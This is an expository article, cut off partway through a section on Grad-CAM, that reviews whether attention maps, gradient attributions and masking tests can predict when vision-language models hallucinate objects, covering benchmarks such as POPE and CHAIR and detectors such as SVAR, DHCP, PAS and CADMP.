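# Do explanation methods predict when vision-language models will fail?

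## How vision-language models answer, and what it means to predict a failure

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. It can answer "Yes" or "No" when asked "Is there a dog in this picture?", or write a caption when asked to describe a photograph. People use VLMs to read charts and documents and to operate software, and blind people use them to find out what a camera is pointing at. VLMs also make mistakes. A wrong answer reads as smoothly as a right one, and blind users mostly cannot check it against the photograph.

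Researchers have several ways of computing which parts of an image an answer depended on, and they usually draw the result as a heatmap over the picture. Any number or map of this kind is an explanation signal. When a model answers a question about a dog, a heatmap concentrated on the dog is a reason to believe the answer only if explanation signals differ between right and wrong answers, reliably enough for a program to flag the wrong ones without access to the right answer. A score used to flag wrong answers in this way is a failure predictor, and it should be higher when the model's answer is wrong.

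### From pixels to words

Most VLMs have three parts: a vision encoder, a projector and a language model. LLaVA-1.5, a small open model that appears throughout this research, is a useful example. *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026) describes its encoder as turning a 336-by-336-pixel image into a grid of 24 by 24 patches, 576 in all, with one vector (a list of numbers) for each. The projector, a two-layer network, then converts these vectors into the format that the language model uses for tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The language model processes the resulting 576 patch tokens much as it processes text.

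The encoder mixes information across the image, so a patch token can carry information from outside its own 14 by 14 pixels. For example, the token for a patch of lawn can carry information about the dog standing next to it. Du, Nian and colleagues (2026) give this warning about their own experiments in *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, and it applies to every heatmap drawn over patches.

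Newer models feed images into the language model in different ways. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), Qwen3-VL merges each two-by-two block of visual features into one token, and also adds features from three intermediate levels of the encoder inside the first three layers of the language model. Gemma 4 12B Unified has no separate encoder and projects regions of 48 by 48 pixels into the language model, a design that *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) adapts for its experiments. Models with similar designs can also use the image differently. Du and colleagues recoloured one object in a photograph, fed the altered version in at only one of the points where image features enter the language model, and asked for the object's colour. In the original DeepStack model, altering the image at the deeper entry points changed 63% of the answers, while altering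 it at the main entry point changed 5%. In two sizes of Qwen3-VL, altering it at the main entry point changed 65–74% of the answers, and altering it at the deeper ones changed none. A finding about how one VLM uses its image tokens is therefore weak evidence about another VLM.

The language model is a decoder, which means it generates text one token at a time. Its input is a single sequence made up of standing instructions, the patch tokens and the question. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it to the sequence and repeats the process. Answering "yes" may take one step and a detailed caption a hundred or so, with each new word depending on the earlier words as well as on the image.

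The decoder is a stack of layers, 32 in the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. The model keeps a vector called the hidden state at every position in the sequence, and each layer updates it. After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state $h$ at the final position by an output matrix $W_U$ to get a score for each possible next token. The softmax function then rescales these scores into probabilities, $\text{softmax}(W_U h)$, which are positive and add up to one.

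Layers move information between positions by attention. At position $t$, where the next word is due, a layer computes a query vector $q_t$. Every position $j$ up to that point, whether it holds a patch or a word, supplies a key vector $k_j$ of length $d_k$. The attention weight on position $j$ is

$$\alpha_{tj} = \frac{\exp(q_t^\top k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{i \le t}\exp(q_t^\top k_i/\sqrt{d_k})}$$

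and the layer uses these weights to average information from all the positions. Each layer does this several times in parallel, with different learned queries and keys, and each parallel copy is a head. One generated word therefore comes with a separate set of weights for every head in every layer.

Hidden states are hard to interpret directly, but a technique called the logit lens can help. It applies the output matrix to a hidden state from a middle layer, as if it came from the last layer, to see which words score highest. It also works on patch tokens. In *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that in LLaVA-1.5-7B the highest-scoring word begins to match the patch's content only around layers 19 to 26. In earlier layers, the word has little to do with the patch.

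### Attention, gradients and masking

Suppose the model has answered "Yes" to the dog question. An attention map takes the weights on the patch tokens at the moment the model produced "Yes" and overlays them on the photograph. This takes almost no extra computation, because the model has already computed the weights. Researchers must choose which layers and heads to use, and their choices differ. For the same LLaVA model, Jiang and colleagues use layers 5 to 18, while Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Attention, Different Truths*, average over layers 20 to 27. More fundamentally, an attention weight measures how much a position contributed to an average inside one layer, and later layers may not use the result. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) warns that attention scores do not directly measure causal influence and can mislead as attributions.

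Gradient attributions measure how fast the model's raw score for "Yes" (its logit, the number that goes into the softmax) would change if each patch token changed a little. Patches whose changes would affect the logit most get a high attribution. Some versions multiply the gradient by the input. Grad-CAM instead uses averaged gradients to weight a layer's feature map, which gives a coarser heatmap. Raw gradients fluctuate from layer to layer and produce speckled heatmaps, and in deep multimodal models the signal often fades or oscillates, as *GLIMPSE* (2025) reports. Recent methods mix families of attribution. For example, the one in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) combines gradients with weights taken from attention, for one generated token at a time. In a long caption that already contains "dog", the word "frisbee"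 may follow from the text as much as from the image, and *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* (2025) finds that such textual expectations confound gradient maps.

Perturbation attributions change the picture and run the model again. If greying out a square over the dog lowers the probability of "Yes" from 0.95 to 0.30, that square mattered. *Why do These Match?* (2019) compares two standard methods, a sliding window that masks one region after another and RISE, which masks random sets of regions. Neither needs access to the model's internals. Attention maps and gradients do, which is why most of the research concerns open models. Perturbation takes more computing time, however. Shapley values, a method from game theory with strong mathematical guarantees, credit each patch with its average contribution across all combinations of the other patches. With 576 patches there are $2^{576}$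 subsets, so in practice researchers approximate the values.

A heatmap must be reduced to a number before it can predict failure, and the numbers in use measure different things. Jiang and colleagues sum the attention weight that a generated word places on the whole image rather than on the text. Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, measure sharpness. They rescale the map so that its patch weights $m_s$ sum to one and compute the entropy $-\sum_s m_s \log m_s$, which is low when a few patches take nearly all the weight. They also count the separate regions left after thresholding the map. Evidence about the amount of attention is not evidence about its sharpness, because a word can place a lot of weight on the image but spread it over many patches, or place little and concentrate it in one spot.

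### Why a good heatmap does not make a right answer

If the heatmap for "Yes" highlights the bottom left corner of the image, where something brown and furry lies on a rug, a viewer might conclude that the answer depended on that corner, that the corner is a sensible place for the evidence to be, and that the answer is right. People often treat these claims as one, but each needs its own support.

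Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what actually determined the model's output, which here means whether the answer really depended on the corner. It differs from plausibility, which is how sensible the explanation seems to a person. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) argues that an explanation can have either quality without the other, and that confusing them is dangerous because a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Researchers can't observe the decision process directly, so they test faithfulness through proxies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that these proxies rest on different assumptions and that their results can vary across tasks and models.

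A heatmap locates the evidence but doesn't show how the model interpreted it. Suppose the map is perfectly faithful and highlights the corner where a person would check, but the thing on the rug is a stuffed toy. The answer is wrong, yet a real dog lying there might have produced the same map. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives an example from an image classifier. For a photograph of a dog, the map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute". Mann and colleagues asked a VLM, Google's 3-billion-parameter PaliGemma, "Is the dog wearing a collar?" Its attention was tightly concentrated in a single region, but it answered "No" when the correct answer was "Yes". A model might also say "Yes" because of a leash and a food bowl and happen to be right, even though no one would approve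 of its map.

So a map can be both faithful and plausible when the model's answer is wrong, but its features could still correlate with correctness. For example, a VLM's attention may tend to be weaker or more scattered when it mentions a dog that isn't in the image than when the dog is there. Someone would have to establish this by counting cases, but the map would then be useful even to a person who doesn't know how attention works. A map doesn't need to be faithful to predict errors, either. If errors are more common towards the end of long captions, any quantity that tends to rise or fall with a word's position in the caption will correlate with errors, even if it has nothing to do with the image.

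### What counts as a failure

To count a model's failures, researchers need questions with known answers. Most studies get these questions in one of two ways, both of which use COCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which annotators marked 80 kinds of object.

*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du et al., 2023) introduced POPE, a benchmark that asks only whether a named object is in an image. The usual setup has 500 images and six questions about each, three with the correct answer "Yes" and three with the correct answer "No". POPE has three versions, which choose the absent objects at random, from the most frequent objects in the dataset, or from the objects that most often appear with those in the image. The third version, called "adversarial", is meant to be the hardest, because a model given a photograph of a dining table may answer "Yes" about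 forks that aren't there. A failure is a wrong "Yes" or "No". Early VLMs did badly on POPE. The original LLaVA answered "Yes" to 95% of the questions in the random version and got 54% right.

The answer key also contains errors. *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) re-annotated all 500 images and found that 9.3% of the questions marked "Yes" should have been marked "No" (a scooter was labeled as a motorcycle, for example, and parsley as broccoli). Another 13.8% were too ambiguous to label. Of the questions marked "No", 1.7% should have been "Yes" and 4.3% were ambiguous. So some of the "failures" that a predictor is supposed to catch are correct answers. Good models also make few errors to predict. On the corrected labels, Ovis2-4B, an open model, averages 94.8% accuracy, or about 140 wrong answers in some 2,700 questions.

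Captions need a different label. The standard one comes from CHAIR, a procedure that Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, designed for scoring captioning systems. It splits a caption into words, makes them singular and maps synonyms onto the 80 COCO categories, so that "player" counts as a person. It takes care that "hot dog" does not count as a dog. Then it compares the result with the objects in the image, which it collects from COCO's object annotations and from captions that people wrote, since either source alone misses things. An object that the caption mentions and the image lacks is a hallucinated object. CHAIR reports two rates:

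$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}} \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

One captioner in that study described a woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench. There was no bench, so one of the caption's three objects was hallucinated and the whole caption counted as a failure.

Work on failure prediction mostly uses the label on each object. *MetaToken* (2024) uses CHAIR to mark every object in a caption as true or hallucinated, then tries to predict that label. The unit of analysis becomes the word rather than the answer, so one caption can supply half a dozen cases. Jiang and colleagues got 4,397 real and 1,842 hallucinated object words from 2,000 images. Hallucination rates can also vary widely with the instruction. When Li and colleagues replaced "Generate a short caption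 of the image" with "Provide a brief description of the given image", the share of captions with a hallucinated object rose from 25.4% to 76.8% for one model, mPLUG-Owl, whose captions nearly tripled in length. CHAIR also misses wrong colours, counts and positions, and anything outside its 80 object categories.

### Scoring a failure predictor

The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. Say a model gives five answers. The two wrong ones have risk scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and the three right ones have 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. That makes six pairs of one wrong and one right answer. The wrong answer has the higher score in every pair except 0.4 and 0.5, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect predictor gives 1.

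AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) tested an image classifier whose wrong answers had an average confidence of 80%. Confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.93, because the right answers tended to score even higher. Hendrycks and Gimpel also caution that AUROC is not ideal when one class is much rarer than the other. For example, if 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, a detector that flags 80% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones will flag 230 answers, 190 of which are right.

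Labeling errors in a benchmark also distort AUROC. *SpecLook* (2026) speeds up VLM agents that inspect images, and it includes a reliability score. For the same answers on POPE, that score's AUROC was 80.5% with the original labels and 89.6% with the corrected ones.

Some studies instead report a signal's correlation with correctness, which is the ordinary correlation coefficient with right answers coded as 1 and wrong ones as 0. It runs from −1 to 1, and a value near 0 means the signal has no straight-line relation to correctness, though a more complicated relation is possible.

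Selective prediction means answering only when the risk score is low enough and abstaining otherwise. Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. In the example with five answers, a cut-off of 0.35 lets through two answers, both right, so coverage is 40% and risk is zero. Raising the cut-off to 0.45 adds a wrong answer, which brings coverage to 60% and risk to one in three. In *Reliable Visual Question Answering*, Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues (2022) found that their best models were over 70% accurate but, with the model's own probability as the score, could answer fewer than 7.5% of questions at a risk of 1%. *Look Again Before You Abstain* (2026) applies coverage and risk to the separate claims within a description, so that a system can remove a doubtful claim and keep the rest.

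### Three positions

Some researchers hold that explanation signals do reveal errors. Jiang and colleagues argue this for attention, because they found that words for real objects place more weight on the image than words for hallucinated ones. Others hold that where a model attends is weak evidence of whether it is right. Wang and colleagues found equally strong attention for real and hallucinated objects in the layers they chose, and Mann and colleagues found almost no correlation between the sharpness of attention and correctness. A rival view is that the model's uncertainty and hidden states are better evidence. Researchers who take this view usually use self-consistency, the share of several sampled answers that agree with the most common one, and hidden-state probes, small classifiers trained to predict from internal activations whether an answer is right. Mann and colleagues both doubt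 attention and favor these methods, but a person could doubt attention and also distrust the probes.

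## The case that attention reveals errors

A VLM may write "dog" in a caption because image patches show a dog and the model carries that information to the position where it predicts the next word. It may also write "dog" because the caption already mentions a man throwing a frisbee in a park, which makes the word likely whatever the image contains. Language models learn many such associations from text, which usually lead to true sentences. Researchers who expect attention to reveal errors argue that hallucinated objects come mainly from these associations, since nothing in the image supports them.

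Hoang-Xuan, Vu and colleagues (2025) point out in *PAS* that attention is the only way for information to pass between positions while the decoder computes a token, because every other operation works on one position at a time. A word that depends on the image must therefore get image information through attention, while a word that comes from habit can be produced with less attention.

The argument has two gaps. First, a new word can get visual information indirectly, from earlier words that attended to the image. Second, some errors, such as mistaking a stuffed toy for a dog, don't come from habit. The argument therefore makes it plausible that attention differs between real and hallucinated objects, but the size of the difference has to be measured.

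### How much attention goes to the image

Jiang and colleagues started this line of work with a very simple score. For a generated word $y$, they add up the attention weights on all $n$ image tokens in one head $h$ of one layer $\ell$, and call the sum the visual attention ratio (VAR). They then average over the $H$ heads of each layer and add up layers 5 to 18, which gives the summed visual attention ratio (SVAR):

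$$\text{VAR}^{(\ell,h)}(y) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha^{(\ell,h)}_{y,i} \qquad\qquad \text{SVAR}(y) = \sum_{\ell=5}^{18} \frac{\text{VAR}^{(\ell,1)}(y) + \dots + \text{VAR}^{(\ell,H)}(y)}{H}$$

Each of the 14 layers contributes between 0 and 1, so the highest possible score is 14. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, attention to the image is high from layer 5 to layer 26, but the logit lens yields fitting words for the image patches only from layer 19. Jiang and colleagues conclude that layers 5 to 18 move visual information to the position of the word and that the later layers interpret it. If the earlier layers move too little information, the later layers have to produce a word without enough visual evidence.

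To test the score, they had the model describe 2,000 COCO photographs in detail and computed SVAR for every object word, using the first token where a name had several. SVAR averaged 1.70 for real objects and 1.25 for hallucinated ones. Averaged over the 14 layers, that is about 12% of the attention for real objects and 9% for hallucinated ones. The AUROC was 0.74, meaning that if you pair a real object with a hallucinated one at random, SVAR ranks them in the wrong order roughly a quarter of the time. That is still about nine points better than internal confidence, an earlier score that applies the logit lens to every image patch at every layer and takes the highest probability for the object's name.

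Averaging over heads discards a lot of useful information. When Jiang and colleagues kept the 14 × 32 = 448 separate VAR values and trained a small neural network on them, the AUROC rose to 0.90. The same network did nearly as well with layers 0 to 4 (also 0.90, to two decimals) and reached 0.84 with the last five layers. These results support using VAR to detect errors, but they complicate the explanation, because the information isn't confined to the layers where the model supposedly gathers its visual evidence.

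An intervention supports the explanation better. Jiang and colleagues increased attention to the image while the model was writing, especially to regions that several heads already attended to. In layers 5 to 18, this cut the share of captions with a hallucinated object from 53% to 25%. It barely changed the captions' F1 score, which combines the share of the image's objects they mention with the share of their mentions that are correct. The same change in layers 19 to 26 had no benefit. A slightly larger increase in attention cut the share of captions with a hallucinated object to 1%, but F1 fell from 76 to 49, because the captions mentioned few objects and so had few chances to be wrong.

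The difference in SVAR also appeared in LLaVA-1.5-13B and in two other 7-billion-parameter models, MiniGPT-4 and Shikra. In Shikra, real objects scored 5.86 and hallucinated ones 5.43 over 11 layers, so about half of the attention went to the image in both cases. SVAR was no better than internal confidence for this model. Jiang and colleagues list this as a limitation, along with the need to choose the range of layers for each model, partly by judgment.

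### Learning the pattern from labeled answers

*DHCP* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) takes a similar approach to the 448-number network but uses many more inputs. The method, whose name stands for detecting hallucinations by cross-modal attention patterns, records the attention weight for every image patch in every head of every layer, averaged over the answer's tokens. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, that makes 576 × 32 × 32 = 589,824 numbers per answer. A two-layer neural network uses them all to classify the answer as hallucinated or not.

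The detector was trained on 326,448 questions in the style of POPE, built from COCO photographs, and tested on another 81,612 about different photographs. LLaVA-1.5-7B got 13% of the test questions wrong. The detector caught 86% of these errors, and 82% of the answers it flagged were wrong. The figures for Qwen2.5-VL-7B were 88% and 87%. Every answer is "Yes" or "No", so flipping a wrong answer corrects it. Flipping the flagged answers raised LLaVA's accuracy on the adversarial version of POPE from 85% to 95%.

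These are the most impressive numbers in this line of work, but the detector is large (its first layer alone has about 75 million weights) and learns from hundreds of thousands of labeled questions about the same 80 kinds of object that appear in the test. It may therefore learn a good deal about COCO. When Zhang and colleagues applied it to photographs from another dataset, GQA, it caught 56% of LLaVA's errors, and only 36% of the answers it flagged were errors.

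How well a detector works also depends on the kind of error. Zhang and colleagues trained one for a fourth model, InstructBLIP-7B, on AMBER, a benchmark that asks about attributes and relations as well as objects. On questions about whether an object is present, the detector caught 95% of the errors with hardly any false alarms. On questions about relations, such as whether one thing is to the left of another, it caught 92% of the errors but also flagged 77% of the right answers, so it was close to flagging everything. This is roughly what we would expect from the argument from habit, since a model can attend to both a cup and a plate in a picture and still mix up left and right.

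Zhang and colleagues also examined false alarms, the correct answers that the detector flagged as errors, on one version of their POPE-style test. The difference between the probabilities of "yes" and "no" averaged 0.79 for correct answers that the detector passed and 0.49 for those it flagged. They conclude that many false alarms are lucky guesses and that the detector is better than its scores suggest. But the detector may also be picking up the model's uncertainty, which anyone can measure from the output probabilities without using the attention weights.

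Captions are harder for this method because it averages over the whole text, and two hallucinated words in a 50-token caption barely change the average. Of the captions Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrote, 24% contained a hallucinated object. The method flagged half of these, and 41% of all the captions it flagged did contain a hallucinated object. Most later methods therefore score each object word separately.

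### Attention to the model's own text

If hallucinations come from language habit, the part of the caption that the model has already written should matter as much as the image. Hoang-Xuan and colleagues call this text the prelim. They hypothesize that an object word is likely to be a hallucination when it depends heavily on the prelim and little on the image.

They first tested this without attention. The mutual information between the image and the next word, given the text so far, is

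$$I = \text{entropy}(\text{word} \mid \text{text}) - \text{entropy}(\text{word} \mid \text{text and image})$$

where the text is the instruction and the prelim. This is the drop in the model's uncertainty about the next word when it gets to see the image. A value near zero means that the image made no difference. A VLM can't easily report what it would predict with no image at all, so Hoang-Xuan and colleagues fed it the same caption with other photographs, one for each kind of object in the dataset, and averaged the predictions. A simpler variant compares only the object word's logit with the right photograph and with the others. Over three models and two datasets, this variant had an average AUROC of 0.82. Words that the model would have written anyway are indeed more often wrong, and this result doesn't depend on any reading of attention weights.

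With COCO's 80 categories, however, the procedure needs 80 extra runs of the model for every word. The Prelim Attention Score (PAS) replaces it with a sum of weights from one layer, here for the word $y_k$ at position $k$:

$$\text{PAS}(y_k) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\;\sum_{j \,\in\, \text{prelim}} \alpha^{(0,h)}_{k,j}$$

A high PAS means a high risk. PAS needs no training, and its average AUROC was 0.85, against 0.80 for SVAR on the same captions. Most of the advantage came from Shikra, where SVAR is weak (0.72 on COCO, against 0.85 for PAS). The difference was small on LLaVA-1.5-7B (0.84 against 0.82), and SVAR did slightly better on MiniGPT-4.

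The formula uses layer 0, the first, because it gave the best results. This is odd for a score that is supposed to show what a word depends on, since no layer has yet combined the word with anything at that point. A word's attention weights add up to one across the image, the instruction, the prelim and the marker that opens the sequence. In layer 0 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, attention to the prelim, the image and the instruction each had an AUROC of 0.84, and attention to the opening marker had one of 0.83. For all but the prelim, low attention was the warning sign. Hoang-Xuan and colleagues attribute this to the softmax, which forces the other shares down when one goes up. They are probably right, but then the result can't show that the prelim is the share that matters. A word's position in the caption may also be a confounder, a third factor that affects both the signal and the error rate, because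 the sum has more terms as the caption gets longer.

PAS also applies to fewer tasks than DHCP. A model answering "Yes" or "No" has no earlier output, or prelim, to attend to. Hoang-Xuan and colleagues tested PAS only on open-ended descriptions.

### Attention sinks and compact regions

Any score that adds up attention over the image includes some attention that has nothing to do with the word being examined. *See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) mapped attention in LLaVA-1.5-7B and found that a few patches get high weights whatever the word is. In a photograph with a knife and a cup, the same irrelevant patches got high weights for both "knife" and "cup". Language models similarly give high weights to the marker that opens a sequence and to punctuation. Researchers call such tokens attention sinks.

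Sinks have a recognizable signature in the hidden state. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, whose hidden states have 4,096 entries, two of these entries (numbers 1415 and 2533) become enormous for a sink and stay ordinary for other tokens. Kang and colleagues measure this as

$$\phi(x) = \max_{d \,\in\, \{1415,\, 2533\}} \frac{|x[d]|}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{d'=1}^{D} x[d']^2}}$$

where $D$ is the length of the hidden state $x$. They count a token as a sink when $\phi$ is at least 20, that is, when one of the two entries is twenty times the typical size. The same two entries are extreme for the opening marker, and they come from the underlying language model, so the sinks seem to be a habit that the VLM inherited. When Kang and colleagues removed the sink patches, the model's performance barely changed. A heatmap can therefore have its brightest spot on a patch that contributes next to nothing, and SVAR counts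 that spot in full.

Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Global Scores*, designed a score to withstand this. They start from the idea that a real object is somewhere in particular, so attention for its name should form a compact region, while attention for a hallucinated object should scatter. At each layer they average the attention map over heads and keep the top 10% of patches. Neighbouring patches, including diagonal neighbours, join into blobs. They discard the small blobs, because sinks tend to be isolated patches. Let $m$ be the attention on the blobs that survive, and let $\hat{H}$ be the entropy of the attention over the other 90% of patches, scaled so that 1 means perfectly even. The Attention Dispersion Score is

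$$\text{ADS} = (1 - m)\cdot \hat{H}$$

If the blobs receive 0.6 of the attention and the rest is fairly even, with $\hat{H}$ at 0.9, the score is 0.36. If they receive only 0.1 and $\hat{H}$ is 0.95, the score is 0.86, which suggests a hallucination. The filter could also remove small objects, such as a spoon that covers two patches, along with the sinks.

Nguyen and colleagues combine ADS with a second score, Cross-modal Grounding Consistency, which compares the word's hidden state with that of each patch and averages the similarities of the best-matching patches. This second score doesn't use attention, so the combined detector is a test of more than where the model attends. On captions for 4,000 COCO images, a classifier using both scores from every layer had an AUROC of 0.88 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 0.94 for both Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL-2.5-8B. In a separate comparison, ADS alone reached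 0.86, 0.93 and 0.90, so attention accounts for most of the performance.

It is hard to say how much better this is than SVAR, because Nguyen and colleagues report 0.75 for a trained version of SVAR on LLaVA in their main comparison and 0.85 in a supplementary one. They also tested both methods on POPE, where LLaVA gave 217 wrong answers and 3,339 right ones. Their detector's AUROC was 0.75. SVAR's was 0.37, which is worse than guessing and means that wrong answers tended to come with more attention to the image. The link between low attention and error evidently can reverse when the model answers yes or no instead of naming objects in a caption.

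### How attention shifts from layer to layer

The most recent of these detectors looks at movement. Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts*, suppose that a model with good visual evidence keeps attending to roughly the same places as it goes through its layers, and that a model without it jumps around. Their method, CADMP, averages the heads at each layer $i$ and rescales the attention on the patches to sum to one, which gives a distribution $p_i$. It then measures the change from the previous layer with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

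$$K_i = \sum_{x} p_i(x)\,\log\frac{p_i(x)}{p_{i-1}(x)}$$

If attention over an image's three patches is 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 in one layer and 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 in the next, the divergence between the layers is about 0.05. If the next layer instead has 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the divergence is about 1.46. LLaVA-1.5-7B has 32 layers, so it has 31 such values, which Wen and colleagues call the drift profile. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, hallucinated objects had a higher average profile than real ones, mostly between layers 8 and 16.

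CADMP then tests whether the word depends on the part of the image the model attended to. It finds the largest jump in the drift profile, takes the attention map from the layer just before it, and greys out the 30% of the image with the most attention. It then runs the model again with the same text and records the new probability of the same word. If the probability barely changes, the word probably came from somewhere other than that region. A small neural network takes the drift profile, the two probabilities and their difference (34 numbers in all for LLaVA) and returns a risk score.

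Wen and colleagues tested CADMP on captions for 5,000 COCO images and kept all the words from one image on the same side of the split between training and test data, a precaution that Jiang and colleagues don't mention. They also removed parts of the detector to see what each contributed:

| AUROC on COCO captions | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL-2.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift profile alone | 0.857 | 0.803 | 0.863 |
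| Masking features alone | 0.728 | 0.661 | 0.578 |
| Both | 0.874 | 0.826 | 0.871 |
| SVAR, same captions | 0.809 | 0.742 | 0.825 |
| DHCP, same captions | 0.818 | 0.720 | 0.788 |

The drift profile accounts for nearly all of the method's performance. Masking is the more intuitive half of the method and takes an extra run of the model, but it adds only one or two points. Greying out the image may contribute even less than that, because the masking features also include the word's original probability, which is the model's ordinary confidence. Covering anywhere from 10% to 50% of the image, or using black or white instead of grey, changed the result by less than one point.

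Another ablation fits less well with the explanation based on jumps. On LLaVA, the AUROC was 0.880 with the whole drift profile, 0.806 with only the profile's mean, maximum and standard deviation, and 0.727 with only the maximum, which is the size of the largest jump. The complete detector also scores 0.880 in the tests of the mask, so this comparison probably kept the masking features throughout. If it did, adding the size of the largest jump didn't improve on the 0.728 that masking reaches without it. The useful information is in the shape of the whole profile, which a classifier can learn but a person couldn't easily check.

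CADMP's lead is also less general than the table suggests. CADMP was best in 16 of 18 comparisons across three datasets, but on POPE it barely beat the plain entropy of the model's output, and it lost accuracy when the training and test questions came from different datasets. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to DHCP. Wen and colleagues averaged DHCP's input over attention heads for the captions, and their POPE data had 9,000 questions, while Zhang and colleagues used over 300,000 for training alone. On LLaVA's POPE answers, this version of DHCP had an AUROC of only 0.61.

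No study in this line of work tests all the methods on the same captions, so it isn't clear that the later ones have improved on the network that Jiang and colleagues trained on 448 attention sums in 2024. That network's 0.90 on LLaVA's captions is still among the highest figures.

### Warning signs before the word

All of the caption methods so far work only after the model has produced an object word. Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *HALMES*, test whether attention gives an earlier warning. They generated answers for 5,000 COCO images and, for each object word, collected attention features only from the tokens before it. The features are VAR for every layer and head, average attention to the instruction and to the earlier text, the ratio of text to image attention, and the entropy of attention over all tokens. A small network then predicted whether the coming object would be hallucinated.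 Its AUROC was 0.91 for both Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B, which are considerably newer than LLaVA-1.5. For Qwen3-VL-8B, it flagged 86% of the hallucinated objects and 13% of the real ones.

Some of the differences ran the opposite way from those behind SVAR and PAS. Before a hallucinated object, attention to the image was lower in the early layers but higher in the middle and deep ones, and attention to the earlier text was lower. The lower attention to text may partly result from the method. PAS adds up the attention on earlier words, while Hu and colleagues take the average per word, which tends to shrink as the text grows. They also dropped every real object that came after the first hallucinated one in an answer, so the real objects in their data appear earlier in the text on average. Neither choice obviously explains the higher attention to the image. The entropy result, that attention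 was more diffuse before hallucinated objects, agrees with Nguyen and colleagues.

Hu and colleagues also used the detector to decide when to apply contrastive decoding, a correction method that runs the model a second time on a distorted input and lowers the scores of words that the distorted run favours. Correcting every step can spoil good captions, so HALMES applies the correction only when the risk score is high, which happened at about 70% of steps. On 100 COCO images, 12.3% of the objects mentioned were hallucinated, averaged over five versions of contrastive decoding. When the correction was applied to a random 70% of steps instead, the figure was 14.6%, and the captions covered fewer of the objects in the images. The sample is small, but the random control is the right one because it shows that the timing of the correction matters as well as the amount.

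Attention features therefore contain enough information about hallucinated objects in open models of 4 to 13 billion parameters to rank most object words correctly and to improve a correction method. There is much less evidence that they reveal errors about attributes and relations. These results also don't give people a rule for reading heatmaps, because the best detectors learn a separate pattern for each model, and more attention to the image was associated with right answers in some tests and wrong answers in others.

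## The case for saliency maps, feature attribution and masking tests

A layer uses attention weights to average a vector from each position, called its value, so a large weight on a value close to zero contributes almost nothing. The attention sinks that Kang and colleagues removed from LLaVA-1.5-7B are an extreme case, since they had some of the highest weights in the image but removing them hardly affected performance. Attention weights also can't be negative, which Parcalabescu and Frank (2022) criticize in *MM-SHAP*. A caption word that doesn't fit the image should lower the model's score for the match, and an attention map can't show this.

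On this view, attention only routes information, so predicting failure requires finding out what the output depends on. If a VLM says "Yes" when asked whether an image contains a dog, and would say so just as confidently with the dog painted over, its answer didn't depend on the dog and may be right only by luck. Dependence is also easier to check than the meaning of an attention weight, because anyone can change the image and run the model again. But a model that mistakes a stuffed toy for a dog relies on the right part of the image and is still wrong. The argument therefore implies that some errors will occur when the model ignores the relevant part of the image or relies on the wrong part, but not how many.

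### Gradients and relevance propagation

Gradients are the cheapest way to estimate dependence, but they describe only small changes, which is a problem when the model is already sure. Suppose the score rises steadily as a patch brightens from black, reaches 1 at half brightness and then stays there. At full brightness the gradient is zero, although the patch is the only reason for the score. A method called integrated gradients, which *Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes, averages the gradient along a straight path from a blank baseline $x^b$ to the actual input $x$:

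$$A_j = (x_j - x^b_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x^b + a\,(x - x^b)\big)}{\partial x_j}\,da$$

In the example, the gradient is 2 for half of the path and 0 for the other half, so the patch gets an attribution of 1. The attributions always add up to the difference between the image's score and the baseline's score.

Grad-CAM dates from 2017 and was meant for image classifiers that turn a picture into a stack of feature maps, each a coarse grid showing where some pattern occurs. It takes the gradient of the score $s$ with respect to every cell of feature map $A^k$ and averages over the $Z$ cells, which gives one weight per map. It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative cells to zero:

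$$w_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial s}{\partial A^k_{uv}} \qquad\qquad M_{uv} = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_k w_k A^k_{uv}\Big)$$

If one map responds to fur and fur raises the score for "dog", that map gets a positive weight and the cells showing fur appear bright.

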